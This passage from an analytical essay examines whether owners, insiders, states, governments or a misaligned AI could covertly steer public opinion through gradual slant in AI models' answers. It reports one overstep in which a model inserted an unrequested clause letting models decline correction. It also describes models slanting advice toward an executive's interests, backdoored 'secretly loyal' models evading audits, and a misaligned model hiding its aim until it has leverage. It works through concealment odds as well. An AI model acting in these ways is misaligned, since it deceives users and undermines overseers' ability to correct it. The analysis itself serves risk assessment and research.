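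An assistant can also introduce slant when it edits a user's own writing. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, a 2026 study from the Oxford Internet Institute and the Hasso Plattner Institute, tested how models change posts they are asked to polish. The researchers gave nine models human-written texts on 13 contested topics and told them to preserve the writer's voice and meaning. Software scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) before and after editing. The models still tilted the texts, mostly in the same directions. According to The Next Web's *AI writing tools can subtly steer public opinion, Oxford study finds* (2026), the edits leaned towards gun control, legal marijuana and feminism, and against atheism and the death penalty.

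The slant in a model's edits only partly matched the opinions it gave when asked directly. The correlation across models and topics was 0.41, and on atheism the models spoke favourably but edited posts against it. An auditor who asks an assistant 800 questions about the estate tax every month could therefore miss a slant in the letters to the editor that it helps people write.

The study also examined a feature that lets users of X ask Grok to explain a post. The researchers rebuilt the feature from X's published code and ran it on posts about abortion. Grok's explanations supported the writer's stance more often when the writer opposed abortion. The researchers traced this difference to one guideline in the instructions, which told Grok to "challenge mainstream narratives if necessary". The slant could have arisen without anyone intending it, and outsiders would have trouble identifying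 the guideline as the cause because it never mentions abortion.

### Whether the effects add up

A tilt of 0.05 SD matters only if its effects accumulate, either within each user over time or from one user to another.

For a single user, the outcome depends on what happens to persuasion after about the first month, when the follow-up studies stop. Nobody knows whether the effect that remains by then keeps shrinking or lasts, and the answer makes a large difference. The table shows where opinions would stand at the end of a year-long slant that, at its full size, was as strong as the covert chatbot in the eight-week experiment.

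| What happens to the effect of each conversation | Full slant from the first day | Twelve equal monthly steps |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks to 39 percent every month | 0.04 SD | 0.04 SD |
| Shrinks to 39 percent and then stays | about 0.2 SD | about 0.1 SD |

If the effect keeps shrinking, old conversations stop mattering within a few months, and the shift in opinion levels off at about 1 percentage point however long the slant lasts. The assistant has to keep slanting to maintain that shift. If the remaining effect persists instead, each month adds to the last, and after a year the sudden slant has moved opinion by about 6 points and the gradual one by about 3. Premise 4 is roughly true if the remaining effect persists and false if it keeps shrinking. Gradual slant doesn't produce a larger effect than sudden slant in either case, so the steering actor gains only concealment from small steps.

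Both rows are based on the assumption that hearing about the family farm is as persuasive in the twelfth month as in the first. The same argument probably loses force with repetition, which would make the second row too high. But a user who has come to rely on the assistant may trust it more by the twelfth month.

Effects can also spread between people. In the Oxford and Hasso Plattner model of a social network, the AI system can pull each opinion that people read slightly towards a position it treats as neutral, so it acts like an extra, unseen neighbour whom everybody listens to. Suppose that the average opinion on the estate tax starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, that the AI treats 0.8 as neutral, and that it moves each post 5 percent of the way there, which is 0.015 for a post at the average. If people put a weight of 0.8 on what their neighbours seem to think, the average opinion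 settles at 0.55, a shift more than three times as large as the one in that post.

The model is weaker evidence for accumulation than it may seem. Nine-tenths of the shift occurs within nine rounds of reading and posting, and opinion then levels off. If the AI edits only one post in ten, the shift falls from 0.05 to about 0.006. Because the people in the model never change their initial private opinions, their views return to 0.5 once the edits stop. The tilts again grew as they spread in simulations on real network data from X and Facebook, but these simulations assume that people respond to what they read as the equations describe. The study did not measure whether any actual person's opinion changed.

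Still, the model predicts an effect that the eight-week experiment could not detect. The experiment's 3,160 participants presumably had friends and relatives who used ordinary assistants, and talking with them would have pulled the participants back towards their old opinions. If an assistant slanted everybody's answers, the friends' opinions would have moved too. In a simple version of the model, with a weight of 0.8 on other people's opinions, a slant that reaches everyone moves opinion five times as far as the same slant applied to isolated individuals, but only 1.4 times as far with a weight of 0.3. Nobody has measured which weight is realistic for opinions about taxes.

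Other sources may also cancel the slant. The participants kept reading the news and talking to people during the eight weeks, so the 0.034 SD already allows for ordinary competition, but not for an organised response, such as campaigners for the tax buying more advertising when they notice support slipping. Rival assistants may pull in other directions, as Grok and GPT did when researchers demanded a vote recommendation in October 2026. Even the same assistant can work against the slant. The Algorithms+Elections Project found that ChatGPT's memory tilts its answers by 0.10 SD towards the user's own party, which for many supporters of the tax would outweigh the first step or two of a campaign against it.

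### One point among millions

An effect of 1 percentage point could still matter if an assistant applied it to an entire electorate. In October 2026, 8 percent of adults told Pew that they were asking AI about elections, and in February close to 40 percent of voters said they were at least somewhat likely to. With those shares as low and high estimates, 12 to 60 million people in an electorate of 150 million would ask AI about elections. One percent of them is 120,000 to 600,000 people, or 0.08 to 0.4 percent of all voters.

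The calculation depends on several assumptions, most of which make the number too high:

- **Everyone moves the same way.** In the eight-week experiment the chatbot opposed each person's own view. If an assistant did that to an evenly divided electorate, the changes would cancel.
- **Everyone can switch.** A slant against the estate tax can convert only people who support the tax. If they are half of the users, the range falls to between 60,000 and 300,000.
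- **One assistant answers them all.** An owner with half of the market reaches half as many people.
- **The 1 point is real.** It is small enough to be chance, although the true figure could also be two or three times as large.
- **People who ask about elections are typical.** They probably raise politics more often than the participants did, so they would receive more slant. This assumption may make the number too low.
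- **A changed opinion becomes a changed vote.** *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured the effects of AI conversations on both attitudes and behaviour and found no correlation between them. A small shift in attitude therefore says little about how many people will act differently, in either direction.

Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so a slanted assistant at the top of the range could overturn a lead of 0.8 percentage points. At the bottom, it could overturn a lead of about 0.04 points, after halving the estimate for people who already agree and again for market share. Only a few national votes are that close.

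One open conversation had 21 times the effect of eight covert weeks, so a campaign that argued openly could match a covert slant applied to all users by getting 5 percent of them to have one conversation. Even 5 percent would be hard to reach. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a campaign in the 2026 midterms whose chatbot texted voters and got a reply from 1.7 percent. If everyone who replied had moved by the full 21 points, the average shift among all the voters contacted would have been 0.36 points, about a third of the covert effect.

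### The dispute about the real world

Tadepalli argues that AI persuasion works in studies and fails outside them. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms. Republicans spent about 90 percent of that, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, the opposite of what effective advertising would have produced. The foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject attracted almost no real audience, and some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts. He thinks persuasion is easy in experiments because participants have agreed to pay attention. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thinks that getting people's attention is hard, and that changing a view they already hold is harder. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*,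 reaches a similar conclusion but cautions that it is surprisingly hard to know how persuasive current systems are.

Some writers expect the effects of small slants to add up. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the possibility that large groups using the same biased model could sway a whole population. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda on chatbot design, argues that small nudges, such as which facts an answer presents and which perspectives it highlights, can compound into significant influence.

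Much of the sceptics' evidence concerns people who had to find an audience, such as campaigns trying to get voters to open a text message or Russian trolls trying to get their posts read. An assistant already has hundreds of millions of users who come to it with questions every week. Tadepalli explicitly sets aside cases such as an AI in control of a platform, so his argument doesn't cover the owner of an assistant. The midterms couldn't have revealed a covert slant either, because nobody can detect an effect of 0.4 points or less in the results when polls miss by four points for unknown reasons.

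The eight-week experiment is a much stronger argument for the sceptics, because its chatbot already had its users' attention and still changed their opinions very little. Those who think the effects accumulate rely on single-session laboratory results and a mathematical model, neither of which shows a small effect growing over months in real people. Current evidence favours the view that covert slant has a small effect on opinions about familiar political questions. Whether that effect grows with time is unknown, and extending the eight-week estimate to a year would require guessing how fast people forget.

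A longer version of the same experiment could show whether the effect of a constant covert slant levels off or accumulates. After a year, the effect would be close to 0.04 SD if it levels off and about 0.2 SD if it accumulates. Telling these apart would take roughly 600 people in each group, fewer than the eight-week experiment had, provided that they keep using the chatbot for the whole year. For a slant that grew in monthly steps, the two predictions are closer together, so the study would need about 3,200 people in each group. To detect effects that spread between people, the researchers would have to assign whole towns or workplaces to the slanted version, so that participants' friends received it too. They would also have to mislead all those people about a public question for a year, which an ethics board might well refuse to approve.

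## Who could keep a slant moving one way over many releases

Even if the effects of covert slant add up, somebody has to keep supplying it. A sudden slant has to get through only one release, but a twelve-step campaign against the estate tax needs somebody who, at every release, still wants the same thing, can still change the answers and has not been stopped. In most cases they also have to keep the slant secret each time. Premise 5 is that somebody can do this a dozen times in a row, and how likely that is depends mostly on who they are.

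### The odds of getting through twelve releases

Suppose each release has a 5 percent chance of ending or exposing the campaign. A colleague might object, the person running it might change jobs, or a new training method might wipe out the slant. If these risks are independent, the chance of the campaign getting through all twelve releases is 0.95¹², or 54 percent. If the risk is 10 percent per release, that chance falls to 28 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of finishing, the steering actor would have to keep the risk below 0.9 percent per release.

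Nobody knows the risk, and it surely differs between actors. If half of all campaigns faced no risk and the other half faced 10 percent, the average would still be 5 percent, but 64 percent of campaigns would finish, compared with 54 percent if they all faced the average risk. Nearly four in five of the finishers would have faced no risk. So if a year-long gradual slant ever comes to light, the person behind it probably held a very secure position.

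A campaign that stops partway still has some effect. If the company removes the whole slant as soon as the campaign fails, a 5 percent risk of failure reduces the expected exposure over the year from 3.9 SD-months to 2.6, and a 10 percent risk reduces it to 1.7. If the steering actor loses access but the slant stays at the size it had reached, the expected exposure is 3.1 SD-months at a 5 percent risk and 2.5 at 10 percent.

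### Aiming each step

Whoever is steering users also has to produce a small slant of roughly the right size in each new model. Anthropic has long experience of shaping a model's character, and its researchers find it hard. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training, which is meant to give a model the values its developers want, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic had reported in May that training on cases close to a test of misbehaviour improved the model's score on that test but not on separate audits. The effects of training on documents about the principles Claude should follow, and on stories about AIs behaving admirably, did carry over to unfamiliar cases.

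Someone who trained a model to slant its answers to direct questions about the estate tax might find no slant when users ask for help with a parent's will. The same training might also work differently on the next model. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models given identical alignment training adopted different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave. Training that moved the answers by 0.05 SD in a March release could move them by 0.2 SD in an April release, or not at all.

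Even owners who openly want a partisan chatbot have had mixed results. When Brookings tested Arya, a chatbot from the conservative social network Gab, it gave conservative answers to almost every question, but its answers to 42.5 percent of the 80 questions changed between attempts. Truth Search, the chatbot on Donald Trump's network Truth Social, cited only a handful of mostly conservative outlets and still came out liberal on both the Political Compass Test and the Pew Research Center's quiz. Grok had moved to the right on the Political Compass Test, but the Pew quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal".

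A gradual campaign could succeed even if each step were imprecise. If each step averages 0.05 SD with a random error of about the same size, the errors partly cancel, and twelve steps come to 0.6 SD give or take 0.17. Someone who measures the answers after every release can also correct the next step. But that would take hundreds of scored answers each time, the same audit an outsider might run, and somebody in the company could find the results. Errors that all go one way are more damaging. A new model whose training data happened to favour the tax could undo several months of steps at once.

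A narrow aim may be easier to achieve than a broad one, and a campaign against a single tax needs only a narrow change to the model. The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* cites two studies in which researchers trained models to favour a particular person or group, and the models did so without behaving strangely elsewhere.

### Owners

An owner keeps access for as long as they keep the company. According to the same essay, senior executives can also reach the training systems directly, can bypass monitoring, and will be among the last people whose jobs AI takes over.

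The owner is vulnerable because other people have to do the work. If five employees must know about each step, and each has a 1 percent chance per release of refusing or telling a journalist, the campaign has a 55 percent chance of lasting twelve releases. That is about the same as if it had a 5 percent risk of ending at each release.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar regard such refusals as one of the main historical checks on power. They cite the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when senior US officials resigned rather than carry out President Nixon's order to fire the prosecutor investigating him. They argue that this check weakens once AI systems replace the people who might refuse. An owner whose models prepare the training data and test the releases needs fewer people to cooperate.

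Such models might even lean the owner's way without any instruction. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight frontier models as advisers inside an organisation and found that they slanted their recommendations towards the personal incentives of the chief executive they reported to. They often presented these recommendations as objective business advice. The study covered only business decisions, so the idea that a model preparing another model's training would tilt that model's politics in the same way is only a guess.

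*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* reports that in July 2025, people found Grok 4 consulting Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. Every new model learns who owns it, so this slant could return at each release without anyone adding it again. But it would follow the owner's public opinions, and there would be no reason for it to grow by a fixed amount each month.

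An owner may not need secrecy. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with loyalties that a company declares, but that hidden ones need technical solutions. Musk's open changes to Grok suggest that scrutiny is a weak restraint on a determined owner. If the owner announces that the assistant has been unfair to opponents of the estate tax, correcting this becomes part of the staff's ordinary work. Employees might still resign over the change, but they would have no secret to reveal.

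### Insiders and foreign states

An employee acting alone has a much harder task. *AI Integrity* (2026), which compares the people and organisations that might tamper with a model, notes that insiders know the systems and have legitimate access, but only within their own role and expertise. Someone who can edit the system prompt in March may be on a different team by June, or the company may have rewritten the prompt by then. The two edits to Grok's prompt that xAI blamed on employees in 2025 were each one-off changes, and users found both.

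Being caught is also worse for an insider than for an owner. *AI Integrity* lists criminal prosecution as the consequence, and the essay on secretly loyal AIs points out that a company has to catch someone only once, because it can then dismiss them and the whole industry can shut them out. At a 10 percent risk per release, an insider would have a 72 percent chance of being caught within the year, and would risk prosecution throughout.

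A foreign state could partly make up for this by recruiting a second insider when the first leaves. According to *AI Integrity*, states have few budget constraints, can also break into networks, and face only diplomatic consequences and possible sanctions if caught. Davidson and colleagues think major adversaries will probably have some insiders in each other's leading AI projects. Their judgement is about espionage in general, and nobody has publicly documented a state using an insider to slant an assistant's political answers.

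### Government pressure

A government can push an assistant steadily in one direction without planning any of the changes. If officials complain about chatbots for two years, a company might soften one answer in the spring and drop a phrase in the autumn, each time for reasons that seem sensible to its staff. Nobody at the company has to intend the slant, because the pressure comes from outside, through public complaints. The result might be the same as if someone had planned it.

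The United States in 2025 offers a partial test. The administration's order on buying only neutral AI listed "unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism" among its examples of ideological bias, and several technology executives were courting the president. Brookings found that the mainstream chatbots had barely moved. Its evidence came partly from the Political Compass Test, which it gave them in late 2025. It asked each question three times, in the same wording the researcher David Rozado had used in 2024, and compared its results with his.

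This is evidence against giving in quickly to political pressure, but it can't rule out small steps. If each of the test's 62 questions counts as one independent answer, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 0.18 SD. Monthly steps of 0.05 SD that began with the order in July 2025 would have added up to about 0.15 SD by October, which is less than one standard error. Such pressure might produce the slow rightward movement that *Changing Tunes* measured, but growing caution could explain it too.

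Companies under pressure may also choose to avoid political questions. Brookings found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September 2025, refused to answer far more often than Sonnet 4 had. Refusing offends fewer people than switching sides, but it does little to satisfy an official who wanted a conservative chatbot.

Political pressure lasts only as long as the politicians behind it stay in office, so an election can reverse it before a gradual slant has gone far. A one-party state could keep up the pressure for decades, which makes it the kind of government best placed to sustain a gradual slant in its own country's assistants.

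### A misaligned model and its successors

A misaligned model can slant its answers at any time, but a new release can replace it with a differently trained model. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) explains that each Claude model reflects a slightly different approach to character training, along with many other training decisions. The aim behind a slant would have to survive that training or pass to the next model, which would then have to push the answers a little further.

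*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites work from 2024 in which hidden behaviours survived safety training. It also describes an experiment in which Lamerton and Roger altered versions of the Qwen 2.5 model to favour a chosen party under specific conditions. Auditors who could see only the models' answers failed to tell these versions from ordinary ones, and questioning the models directly never worked. In each case people had put the behaviour there on purpose. According to the essay on secretly loyal AIs, companies' continual retraining is a serious obstacle, because an aim introduced in the ninth month of a year-long training run has to survive the last three months and then further training after release.

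The best evidence that a trait can pass from one model to another is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. In one experiment, they instructed a "teacher" model to love cats and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a "student" model on them. After this training, the student sometimes named cats as its favourite animal.

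Researchers have since disagreed about how robust this is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the preference usually disappeared when the student's instructions differed from those it had seen in training. In one test, a student trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers mentioned wolves in 50 percent of answers under its training instructions and in 13 percent with no instructions, compared with 9 percent before training. They concluded that the effect depended on a low-compute form of training that adds a small set of adjustable numbers to a frozen model, and called it "an unstable channel for behavioral transmission".

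Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, showed that the effect also occurs when training adjusts all of a small model. When teacher and student started as the same model, the student ended up preferring the teacher's animal more strongly than any comparison student did in 97 percent of runs, and the typical gain in those runs was 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting values and had received their training text in a different order, this happened in 19 percent of runs, with a typical gain of 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found the effect in models that also process images, again with large differences between settings.

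A further-trained version of the same model is more likely to inherit a trait than a model built from scratch. But inheritance alone doesn't strengthen a slant, and a gradual slant has to grow with every release. If each new model kept 80 percent of the previous model's slant, about 7 percent would be left after twelve handovers. No published experiment has passed a political lean through a long series of models, and none has shown a released assistant passing one on by itself.

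Inherited biases may also be detectable. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, studied training text from which every explicit mention of a bias had been filtered out. They could often identify the topic of the bias by comparing the text's overall meaning with that of clean text, and did so much more reliably when they knew which model had written the text.

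The rest is conjecture. Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that it would be very difficult to give a prominent model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing. They expected it to become easier once AI systems do most of the work of building new ones, because one disloyal generation could then shape the next. The essay on secretly loyal AIs makes the same argument and predicts that the risk will become serious within a few years. In *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, Lundqvist (2026) describes asking Claude Opus 5.5 to help write documents that would teach another model to accept correction. Claude added an unrequested clause saying that a model may decline to carry out a change it finds abhorrent. The records gave no reason for the clause, and Claude guessed that it had copied a common idea. Lundqvist calls the evidence "highly anecdotal", and the clause came to light because the experiment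 failed.

It is also unclear why a misaligned model would care about the estate tax. According to the essay, an AI with a hidden aim would probably behave well for a long time and act only once it had real leverage. Slanting political answers in the meantime would risk exposure for a small gain, unless the subject affected the model directly, such as how strictly governments should regulate AI. A slant on such a subject could be harder to spot by comparing chatbots, because rival assistants might drift the same way. The essay notes that a human conspirator is unlikely to have reached every company, but flaws in training could make several companies' models misaligned together.

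### Faster releases and less time

At GPT-4o's pace of roughly five major updates a year, twelve steps would take almost two and a half years. A company that edited its system prompt every week could finish them in twelve weeks.

Releasing the steps faster helps only against risks that build up over time, such as staff turnover, a leak or a change of government. If these risks have a 5 percent chance of ending a campaign each month, it has a 23 percent chance of lasting through twelve steps at GPT-4o's pace, 54 percent with monthly steps and 87 percent with weekly ones. If the risk comes from the releases themselves, because each one brings a review, a test or another colleague who has to help, twelve steps are equally risky at any pace. Faster steps also make the slant grow faster, so an auditor who tests every day would catch it sooner.

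The deadline also matters. With a referendum three months away, monthly steps of 0.05 SD would reach only a quarter of the full tilt by polling day. Even with a year to prepare, starting early would add little influence if persuasion keeps fading as fast as it does in the first month, because the last two months of a constant slant would then produce about 85 percent of its influence on the day of the vote. The earlier months would mainly help hide the later slant.

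People who expect AI to change the world soon have a further reason to hurry. Davidson and colleagues noted in 2025 that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI could surpass human experts within five or ten years. An executive who thinks the decisive year is close has little reason to spend it changing voters' minds about a tax. Someone who expects stricter monitoring next year would also rather act now.

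### Which kind of slant each actor would choose

The table compares five plans over a year of monthly releases. It assumes that the steering actor runs a 5 or 10 percent risk each time they act, that a failed plan leaves no slant behind, and that later releases inherit any step the company has not removed.

| Plan | Times the actor must act | Expected exposure at 5% risk (SD-months) | Expected exposure at 10% risk (SD-months) |
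|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 SD for 48 hours before a vote | 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 SD at once, reversed after 3 days | 1 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 SD once, left in place | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.05 SD more each month | 12 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.6 SD at once, left in place | 1 | 6.8 | 6.5 |

For an insider, the small permanent step looks better than the gradual campaign because it produces 44 to 64 percent of the campaign's expected exposure and they take the risk once instead of twelve times. But it would have little effect. If the full tilt moved opinion by 1 percentage point, as the covert chatbot did in eight weeks, a tilt of 0.1 SD would move it by about a sixth of a point. An insider who cares about one particular vote would do better with a brief slant, if they were willing to be caught.

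A misaligned model that expects its developers to replace it also cannot count on a later release in which to increase its slant. It could slant its answers a little for as long as it is in service, or save its influence for one important moment. Gradual slant is realistic for it only if it can shape its successors, which is still conjectural.

A government that wants a lasting slant has little need to schedule gradual changes in secret. It can publish a rule, which would cause a sudden change that everyone knows about, or it can keep complaining and let companies make small adjustments themselves. A brief slant would be harder to arrange, because a company would have to obey within hours and its staff would know why.

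The owner has by far the best chance of completing a slant in twelve steps but usually has the least need to go slowly, because nobody else can easily reverse a slant the owner introduces all at once. An owner would go slowly mainly to keep users from hearing about the slant and discounting the answers. In terms of exposure alone, this beats a sudden change in the first year only if nearly all users would otherwise have heard. An owner who feared a regulator or an advertiser more than sceptical users might still prefer small steps, because each one is easier to explain as routine.
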